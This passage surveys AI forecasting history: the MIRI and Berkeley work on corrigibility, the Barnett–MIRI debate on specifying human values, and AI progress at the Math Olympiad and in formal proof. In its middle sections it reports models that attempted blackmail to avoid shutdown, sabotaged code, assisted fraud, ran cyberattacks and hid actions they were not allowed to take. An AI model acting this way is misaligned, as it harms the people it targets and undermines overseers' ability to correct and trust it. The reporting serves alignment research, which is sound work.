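The first was to understand how a reliable agent should reason. Textbook theories describe a reasoner that is separate from the world and knows every mathematical truth, but a real machine is part of the world it reasons about and has limited time to calculate. For example, the standard theory doesn't cover what probability a machine should give to the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7 before it has calculated the digit, because the theory assumes a reasoner that already knows it.

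The second part was tolerance of errors. MIRI wanted a utility function that would make an agent let people correct it or switch it off, without giving it a reason to get itself switched off. All the proposals from those years had flaws.

The third was to specify the right goal. MIRI's technical agenda gave the example of a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Writing out everything its operators cared about would be "implausible if not impossible", so the machine would have to learn their values from data, much as an image classifier learns to recognise cats.

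At the University of California, Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell took up this third problem in 2016 with a proposal they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, inferring the reward from the behaviour of someone who is pursuing it. But a robot that watched someone get a cup of coffee and adopted the same reward would want coffee for itself. The Berkeley group therefore described a game in which both players receive the person's reward,

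R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and improves its estimate by watching the human, so it has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

The same four researchers used this idea to explain why a robot might accept an off switch. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

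- Act at once, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- Propose the action and let the person decide. If the person allows it only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by letting the person decide, but this depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, this option is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once. A robot that is already certain of θ also gains nothing by asking.

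MIRI's programme and the Berkeley game differed in what information the machine was assumed to have, but in both the machine has an objective and chooses its actions to serve it. A language model has no component that holds such an objective. The nearest equivalent is the preference model that many developers use in training, a second network that learns from people's choices to score answers. That is a form of value learning, so this part of the forecast came true. But the finished chatbot doesn't use the preference model to write its answers.

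### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He distinguished between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. A system that merely understands them might lie about them or keep quiet. Specifying them means producing a function that people can use to rate how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.

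His argument goes roughly like this:

1. MIRI's researchers thought that specifying human values would be hard. Yudkowsky made much of how complex those values are, and Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".
2. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions, and it generally does what people mean, even when that isn't quite what they said.
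3. People will soon be able to ask a model like it whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answers as an adequate value function.
4. One of the two hard parts of the problem is therefore easier than MIRI thought. The other, making an AI care about the function, may be as hard as ever.

Many readers missed the fourth step and thought Barnett was saying that MIRI had expected a superintelligence not to understand people. A year later he blamed the misreading on his own careless wording.

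MIRI researchers replied that the difficulty had always been making the system care. Soares had long held that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind "at anything at all", and that choosing the target was a smaller part. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that he and his colleagues had never suggested that better language understanding would solve much of the problem. One of Barnett's main pieces of evidence was Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother away from a burning building, and the device does so by blowing her out of it. Yudkowsky added a note to the story saying it was about how much information human values contain, not whether an AI could learn them.

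MIRI's agenda supports both sides. It warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would not necessarily pursue them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. MIRI made this argument about caring years before GPT-4. The agenda then says that people's intentions are too complex and vague to write down, which is the problem of specification. Barnett is right that MIRI considered this a serious problem too, though the agenda already proposed learning as the way round it.

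The two sides came closest to agreement on the order in which abilities would arrive. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of a reader's quip that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, a machine able to explain human values would arrive too late for anyone to use it. Barnett suspects that this expectation is partly why specifying human values had looked so hard, and that seems a good guess. Text prediction produced fluent language years ahead of the dangerous abilities, giving safety researchers a tool they had not planned for.

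Barnett's third step has a weakness, though. A value function can agree with people about nearly every ordinary outcome and still fail when a powerful optimiser searches for the highest-scoring one, because the optimiser will find the places where the function is wrong, a problem early writers on the subject called edge instantiation. Today's chatbots don't search outcomes that way when they answer a question, so the problem is less pressing for now, but training that rewards a high score can create a similar pressure.

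The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements that ordinary people would give if asked. Yudkowsky's ideal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, was what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Even by that standard, models may compare well with people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub (2025) considered whether to trust the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human. The researcher thought it would be close, with Claude probably ahead, but remained very worried about future systems.

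Barnett granted in *Matthew Barnett's shortform* that GPT-4's decency could conceivably be fake, or that the model might predict human morality without sharing it. Conversations with GPT-4 could not settle whether it cared, because a model that didn't care would give the same answers as one that did.

### How far good character extends

A better test is to put a model in a situation its training didn't cover. If it cares about behaving well, its good behaviour should carry over. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind at Anthropic, using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can get what it wants by doing something plainly wrong. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from company emails that an executive is having an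 affair and is about to shut it down, and it can try to blackmail the executive.

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such scenarios. The team then trained it further in several ways.

| Further training | Share of runs with misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
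| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because the advice examples look little like the tests. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it over with that person. Training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on close copies of the tests, and it produced a model that also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

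This supports Barnett in one respect. Sonnet 4 wrote the advice examples, then rewrote its answers using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. When the team left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose back to 19%. So the model could produce better judgements than it acted on, and Anthropic could extract them and train on them, much as he had predicted. But MIRI's researchers can cite the same fact, because a model that could write the better answer had still tried blackmail. And when the team selected training examples by the scores of the preference model, the closest thing Anthropic had to a ready-made value function, the results were worse than the 15% in the table.

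The older theory of agents predicted that an AI with almost any goal would resist being shut down, and some of the transcripts fit that prediction. Before resorting to blackmail, one model reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its goal. But Kutasov and colleagues offer a different explanation. The model's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, and they think that in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one scenario Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had some other name, which should make no difference to an agent with a single utility function. In another experiment, training on new stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. These results are easier to explain if the model is a text predictor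 than if it maximises a single utility function, so the older theory predicted the misbehaviour but probably not its cause.

Other evidence is less encouraging about how well the training generalises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never attempted blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models can receive identical training in good behaviour and still learn different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. Developers therefore can't tell which values a model has learned by watching it behave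 well on familiar tasks.

Evidence from newer models has not settled the matter either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents. In December 2026 Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement in a statement of research plans, and it lacks the controlled comparisons of *Teaching Claude Why*, but it covers more recent systems. The post also reports that Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

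The two Anthropic accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much further than others, mostly in experiments on smaller and older models, and they warned that their tests could not rule out harm in other situations. The evidence favours Barnett on specifying values and MIRI on the gap between knowing values and acting on them. Claude's good behaviour depends on the situation and even on the name in the prompt, which fits less well with the picture that both sides often used, of an AI that either cares about human values or doesn't.

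Anthropic trains Claude to defer to people, somewhat as the robot does in the Berkeley off-switch game. To generate its best examples of good conduct in the blackmail-like scenarios, the team temporarily instructed Claude to be open about its uncertainty, object loudly to rules it found unjust and leave the final decision to people. It then removed the instructions and trained the model on the responses. The Berkeley robot defers because its own calculation favours deferring, and a proof gives the conditions under which that holds. Anthropic has no such proof for Claude, so it has to measure how often the model defers, and measure again whenever the model or the situation changes.

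## The Mathematical Olympiad: formal proof was expected, natural language won gold first

When researchers made the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) a goal for AI, they expected the winning system to write proofs that a computer could check, in a formal language such as Lean.

Each year, contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. The problems can be solved without calculus, but most require some insight. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* gives an example from 1987, in which contestants had to prove that for any n of at least 3, there are n points in the plane such that the distance between any two is irrational and any three form a triangle with rational area.

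One solution puts the points on a parabola, at (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. The distance between the i-th and j-th points is |i − j| · √(1 + (i + j)²), which is irrational because adding 1 to a positive square never gives another square. No three of the points lie on one line, so any three form a triangle, and its area is rational because the coordinates are whole numbers. Checking this takes a minute or two. The hard part is thinking of the parabola with no hint of it in the question.

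### The 2019 Grand Challenge

Leonardo de Moura (2019), in *IMO Grand Challenge*, announced the contest that many later forecasters had in mind. De Moura created Lean at Microsoft, and he and his colleagues wanted to see an AI win gold. The IMO Grand Challenge website gave these rules as a first proposal:

- The AI receives each problem as a Lean statement and must answer with a Lean proof.
- Lean's kernel must be able to check each proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a contestant's solution. There is no partial credit.
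- The AI gets the same time as a human contestant and no internet access, but it can use any amount of hardware.
- Its makers must release it as open source before the first day of the exam.

The organisers chose Lean to remove ambiguity about scoring. Its kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas two judges can disagree over whether a proof with a sketchy step deserves six points or seven.

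Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won gold in 1987, joined the organisers. He laughed when he first heard the idea in April 2019, but by September he was less sure, because an algorithm for geometry problems already existed and many Olympiad inequalities have very short proofs. A year later he told Quanta Magazine that the team would have a program search a tree of possible steps, as chess and Go programs do, and throw out thousands of bad ideas until it reached a good one. Daniel Selsam, a founder of the challenge, warned that mathematics was harder than Go because the program would first have to find the right game to play. De Moura guessed that Lean would score zero on the 2020 exam.

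The organisers considered natural language, the method that eventually won, but treated it as a long shot. Jason Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, wrote that if a team "(miraculously)" produced solutions in pure natural language, the result could make the cover of *Nature* or *Science*. Selsam replied that he would bet on the committee accepting such a result as a win. He also noted that every approach proposed so far relied heavily on Lean's tactics, commands that automate part of a proof.

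### Why formal proof looked necessary

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) explains why formal proof was attractive. Formal mathematics requires reasoning and insight, but a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded, as in a game. That check provides the reward that reinforcement learning needs. In 2022 nobody had a reliable automatic grader for proofs in English.

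OpenAI's prover was a language model that wrote Lean tactics. One of the two Olympiad problems it solved, in adapted form, dates from 1964. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, show that

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

The prover's whole solution was

`nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b - a), sq_nonneg (c - b), sq_nonneg (c - a)]`

People wrote the tactic `nlinarith`, which multiplies known inequalities together in pairs and looks for a combination of the products that gives the result. The model supplied the hints in brackets, which say that three squares are not negative. They are good hints because the right side minus the left side equals

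½[(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)²]

and in a triangle none of these factors is negative. A commenter in *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* complained that the tactics did most of the heavy lifting. That is fair for this proof, though finding the hints took some skill, and other proofs by the model had several steps.

Mathematics differs from Go in two ways that made training harder. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, but a prover may have to invent a formula, so it has infinitely many possible moves. OpenAI had the language model suggest a few moves to try. A Go program can also practise against itself and always have an equal opponent, but a prover learns nothing from failing to prove a theorem that is much too hard. OpenAI therefore collected statements of graded difficulty. The model searched for proofs, trained on the ones that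 Lean accepted, and tried again, for eight rounds. It then solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems in formal language, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system. OpenAI said it was still very far from the best students.

### What the forecasters said

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky grew out of a long online discussion in late 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance. In the comments, Christiano said he planned to extend the trends in theorem provers' benchmark results, such as those for gpt-f, an earlier OpenAI prover. Yudkowsky suspected that the field was missing a technique it needed, an "equivalent of neural MCTS". MCTS is Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's chess search.

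Christiano first gave an AI about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024 and less than a 4% chance by the end of 2025. He then went through ten past exams and imagined how a very impressive automated prover would do on each. Gold seemed within its reach on two of them, looked tough but possible on four, and looked unlikely on the other four. He raised his estimate to 8%, compared with Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 16%, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four exams from 2022 to 2025.

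Christiano's 8% was largely an estimate of what one kind of system could do. He later wrote, under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that his main worry had been that a fairly traditional prover would get an easy year. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a fresh idea. In 2021 he suggested a side bet on method, offering 50% on "a pretty narrow class of algorithms" if any AI solved three or more problems. But he thought bets on other subjects would be more useful, and the published bet did not cover method.

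A participant in the same discussion reported that Metaculus forecasters were also doubtful, giving the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025 and a median date of 2039. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity and the progress of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

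| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 2021–22 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2021 | about 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The scores count the July 2025 results as a success, though the Metaculus forecasters had an open-source AI in mind. Everyone in the table scored much worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%. Yudkowsky won the bet, but he too thought gold would probably not come in time. A single question is also a poor test of a forecaster, because someone who gives 8% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect about eight to happen.

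A few people made bolder forecasts. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave AI a 30% chance of gold, based on intuition. Another, who had won an Olympiad silver and served on a competition jury, wrote that some exams suit machines. He thought a dedicated AI might score 35 points on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving the sixth, which was combinatorics. In 2025 AI scored exactly 35 and failed on the sixth problem, also combinatorics, but it did so with general-purpose models. In the thread McAleese started in 2024 in *Stephen McAleese's Shortform*, a commenter recalled predicting in 2021 that reinforcement learning on formal proofs would basically solve mathematics by 2023. He had been wrong about the date, and he would not have guessed that a less formal approach would do so well.

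### AlphaProof and the silver medal of 2024

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, came close to what the Grand Challenge team had planned. It worked like this:

1. DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. This gave AlphaProof millions of formal statements to practise on. Some of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that a program can try to prove or disprove, so it still works as practice.
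2. For each statement, a neural network suggested tactics and the program grew a tree of partial proofs, much as AlphaZero grows a tree of chess positions.
3. Lean checked any proof the program completed. Training then made the network more likely to suggest the steps that had worked, so that it could solve harder problems in the next round.
4. When a contest problem was too hard, AlphaProof made up variations on it and trained on those until it could solve the original.

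This system uses Lean's check of a proof where a chess system uses a win or loss, and it uses the translated problems instead of ones collected by hand, as OpenAI's were. Yudkowsky's guess about a missing technique described it well.

At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a program for geometric deductions, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold.

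DeepMind's systems were also slow. *AI achieves silver medal standard* quotes DeepMind as saying that one problem took minutes and the others up to three days. Eric Wieser (2024) posted the news on the Lean forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Buzzard congratulated the team there, but asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem.

Christiano called the result a pretty good match for what he had feared. The result also shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved, so it arguably solved the hardest problem of the year. But Christiano had set a rule in advance for choosing the hardest problem. Because he expected machines to struggle with combinatorics, the rule chose problem 3 if that problem was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 the rule chose problem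 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve.

After the silver-medal result, the market on the bet rose to 69%, and by early 2025 the median date in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had moved to April 2026. Expectations about method mostly did not change. One trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* expected that the winner "won't be just an LLM", though it might include one.

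In spring 2025 the evidence still favoured formal proof. When researchers gave the latest public reasoning models the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest, the models averaged less than 2 points out of 42. Floris van Doorn (2025), in *Proof or Bluff*, took this as support for his view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean. He wasn't sure how strong the argument was, since new techniques might make language models much better. Just before the International Olympiad in July, Greg Burnham noted for Epoch AI that the best language models could solve two of the six problems on the USA exam. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four problems at the International Olympiad a year earlier, which helps to explain Burnham's 70% forecast that AlphaProof would win gold.

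The organisers of the AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets set up, had instead assumed that AI would work in natural language. Their rules require an AI to read problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that people can read and grade. In November 2024, Buzzard (2024) told a newcomer to the forum that the Grand Challenge was "basically an inactive idea from many years ago".

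### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025 and Google DeepMind two days later. Both systems read the official problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the two sessions of four and a half hours each. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The three former medallists OpenAI had recruited marked its proofs. A few weeks earlier, Myers (2025) had written that coordinators who marked that year's human scripts should also mark the AI's, and that the AI, not its makers, should choose which attempts to submit. OpenAI's procedure did not meet the first condition, but the company published the proofs so other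 mathematicians could check them.

OpenAI said little about training. In its announcement, which Simon Willison copied to his weblog, it credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation while answering. In another statement, which Redwood Research quoted, OpenAI described the system as a language model "doing math and not a specific formal math system". According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people built it in two months, but they started from OpenAI's existing models, so most of the work came before those two months. The team's leader, Alexander Wei, had been a pessimist himself. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of much easier competition problems, by July 2025.

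Google disclosed somewhat more about its system, an advanced version of Gemini called Deep Think. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that the system explores several lines of thought in parallel before settling on an answer. Google had trained it with reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and added some general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Neither company said how much computation its system had used, or exactly how it had rewarded proofs during training. "Natural language" therefore describes the systems' input and output at the exam, and outsiders can't tell whether formal proofs played any part in training.

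In the Lean forum thread *gdm claims gold medal*, Kunvar Thaman (2025) wrote that the assumption of a formal proof system had "turned out to be weak". Others noted that the organisers had offered AI companies Lean versions of the problems, and that OpenAI had declined because it had no plans to use Lean. Mario Carneiro, a specialist in proof assistants, found it a bit funny that Google presented the absence of formal methods as an advantage. Wieser replied that the forum was biased and that the wider public had always seen Lean as a strange restriction.

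### The formal provers arrive

Only days later, on 28 July, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had also reached gold level, with formal proofs of the same five problems in Lean. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* stresses that nobody had to check the proofs by hand, though somebody still had to make sure that the Lean statements matched the exam questions.

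ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered a Lean system called Seed-Prover. In about three days, it solved four problems completely and part of a fifth, earning a silver-level score of 30. It completed the fifth problem after the contest.

The order of the announcements is weak evidence about which method was ahead. The organisers had asked AI companies to delay their results so that the students could have a week of attention, and Harmonic waited longer than OpenAI or Google. The time each system took is better evidence, since Google's and OpenAI's models finished within the students' time limit, while Seed-Prover needed days.

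The new formal provers also relied heavily on language models. Aristotle reasons informally to plan a proof, breaks the plan into smaller claims, and translates those claims into Lean, where a search program tries to prove them. It has a separate solver for geometry. Lean verified the proofs, but much of the reasoning behind them was in ordinary language.

Burnham argued afterwards, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, that the results showed little new about AI's abilities. The exam happened to have five relatively easy problems and one very hard one. AI systems solved the five and failed on the sixth, so nobody learned how they would do on problems in between. His argument also partly defends his own forecast. His 5% for language models covered a solution to problem 3, and both models solved it, so the event he considered unlikely did literally happen. But problem 3 was unusually easy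 for its position.

He has a good case about capability. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four problems the year before, one of them very hard, so solving five easier ones was not a big advance for AI as a whole. It was a bigger advance for language models, which had been failing at written proofs in the spring. A year later, gold had also become cheap. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* covers the 2026 problems, on which the median human contestant scored 16 points.

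### What the bettors should have updated on

People disagreed about whether the predicted event had happened. Christiano accepted that he had lost, and the market on his bet resolved to yes in December 2025. The Grand Challenge remained unmet because the winners did not use Lean and were not open source. When some forum members suggested relaxing the rules, Buzzard answered that the intent had "absolutely" been to require both. Selsam had been ready in 2021 to accept a win in natural language, so the founders seem to have disagreed. Another market, with about $1 million traded, named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its resolution sources. The trades listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

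Most of these questions did not record the method separately. The rules of *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* explicitly allowed both formal and informal proofs, but forecasters gave a single probability covering both. This makes it hard to say how much credit the winner of a bet deserves.

Christiano had promised Yudkowsky one bit of credit because 16% is twice 8%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Christiano's 8% was 7% for formal proof coming first and 1% for natural language. If Yudkowsky's 16% was 13% and 3%, he gave the actual outcome three times the probability Christiano did, and he deserves about 1.6 bits. But he was waiting for a better tree search, so his split could just as well have been 15.5% and 0.5%. Christiano would then have given the actual outcome twice Yudkowsky's probability, and the bit should go to him. Neither man wrote down his split,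 and nobody can reconstruct either one fairly now.

Christiano had also said in advance how an AI winning gold would change his forecasts. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves extremely fast, from 30% to 50%. He gave the second increase because a gold would suggest that progress depends more on who puts in the engineering effort than on smooth scaling. He expected to change his mind somewhat less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. His 4% forecast about those problems was on the right side in all four years.

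The method that won gold should have made one of these updates smaller and the other larger. A specialised prover that suddenly won gold after a burst of investment would have been good evidence for Christiano's point about engineering effort, since few people had worked on theorem proving before. A general-purpose model that improved at mathematics along with much else fits steady progress better, so the hard-takeoff figure should have moved less than he planned. The figure for 2040 arguably should have moved more, because the techniques OpenAI described were meant for general use, whereas a system that writes only Lean can't do most other work.

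Someone extrapolating a trend could have predicted the capability without knowing the method. In *TheBayesian's Shortform*, one forecaster was surprised that ordinary reasoning models had won gold in the way OpenAI described. A reply compared the result with METR's time horizons. OpenAI's o3 model, released three months earlier, could complete tasks that take people 20 minutes with 80% reliability. The reply added six months for the delay between a laboratory's internal models and its public ones. Three doublings in those nine months would give 160 minutes, while Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. Three doublings is generous, since METR's pace of one every 131 days gives about two in nine months, or roughly 84 minutes, but that is still close to 90. METR measured software tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

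The extrapolation would have been just as accurate if AlphaProof had won. But the method mattered to anyone deciding how to check AI-written mathematics, because the kernel could have checked AlphaProof's proofs, while people had to read the winning ones.

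## Research mathematics in 2026: computer checking returned as the last step

In 2026, language models went beyond the Olympiad and began to settle open research problems. They also became able to translate very long proofs into Lean, so a computer could check many of the results after all. Two earlier forecasts had predicted these steps in the opposite order.

### Two forecasts that put formal proof first

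Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that autoformalization, or automatic translation into formal language, was a promising way for machines to learn general reasoning. In a draft from July 2019, he had gone further, predicting that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade. He thought the best chance of this was to use autoformalization to create a superhuman mathematician first.

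A system that worked only with formal mathematics would have been simpler to engineer. But people had formalized so little mathematics that the system would run short of practice problems, and somebody would have to translate every new subject by hand. The system might also develop its own definitions, an "alien mathematics" that people would struggle to decipher.

Szegedy therefore wanted one system to learn translation and reasoning together. When a textbook leaves out a step, a better reasoner can fill the gap and finish the translation, and each finished translation gives the reasoner more to learn from. But the system could also train on its own mistranslations and get worse at translating. He expected problem solving at or above the human level to follow very soon after translation worked.

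Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, described a similar order of events in notes for a 2023 lecture. Kontorovich, in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, offered three conjectures:

- A language model that learns only from ordinary language will not become a reliable reasoner about professional-level mathematics.
- AI will come to help mathematicians through an adversarial process, probably one that involves a proof assistant such as Lean.
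- The main bottleneck is formal mathematics, and AI needs orders of magnitude more of it.

He explained his first conjecture by comparing mathematics with music. A Bach chorale that is 98% believable would be delightful, but a proof that is 98% correct may be worthless, since the missing 2% can be as hard as the original problem. He supported his third conjecture by comparing the trillions of data points that language models train on with the 10 million or so in formal libraries. People would never write a trillion lines by hand, so AI would need to get very good at formalizing known proofs before it could help with new ones. He acknowledged that OpenAI and Google were working to prove his first conjecture wrong.

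Kontorovich also imagined an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. In his "nightmare scenario", the proof would be a million incomprehensible lines, and people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. He added in a footnote that another AI might explain it to them. He thought any AI proof of the hypothesis was "distant science fiction" and aimed for something more modest. A mathematician would ask a chatbot about a small step in an argument, and the chatbot would interact repeatedly with Lean, then return an answer in ordinary language with a formal certificate attached.

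### Translation becomes reliable

Autoformalization still worked badly in May 2026. Meta published a paper that month claiming to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but it was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics. In early September, Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

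Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. Claude followed a later, simplified version of Wiles's proof, so the main ideas were human. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics. By comparison, Szegedy had estimated that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns packing spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

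Dozens of copies of Claude worked at once. At first they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that maps which theorems depend on which. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me stored statements and proofs in separate files, which saved computation, and described each theorem in ordinary language so that agents could find results to reuse. The model was general-purpose, not a dedicated prover. By November 9 Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast.

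That month the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages and that no one person had fully understood. While doing so, Axiom found 96 minor, fixable errors in 47 published papers.

AI discovered new mathematics before reliable translation was available. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have inverses.

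### Counting OpenAI's results

On October 6 OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about 9% of them. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders know little about how the model found the others.

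Published figures for the share of this work that Lean had checked range from a third to nearly half, mostly because they measure different things. The most detailed come from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Kevin Buzzard, an organiser of the IMO Grand Challenge. The count of 377 results below is Quanta Magazine's, as reported by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

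| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Papers |
| 372 | Open problems (Leech and colleagues) |
| 377 | Results (Quanta Magazine) |
| About 45% | Papers with any Lean code, which would be about 325 (Buzzard) |
| 42% | Share with a complete Lean certificate (Leech and colleagues) |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code (Buzzard) |
| About 38 | Theorems among those 290 whose code does not state the paper's main result (Buzzard) |
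| About a third | Share with formal proofs (Quanta Magazine) |

There are nearly two papers for every problem, partly because some papers prove results that others rely on. Subtracting Buzzard's 38 from his 290 leaves about 252 theorems. If each belongs to a different paper, that is 35% of the 722 papers, which fits "about a third". The 42% figure would mean about 303 papers, so it probably includes papers whose code proves only a lesser result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

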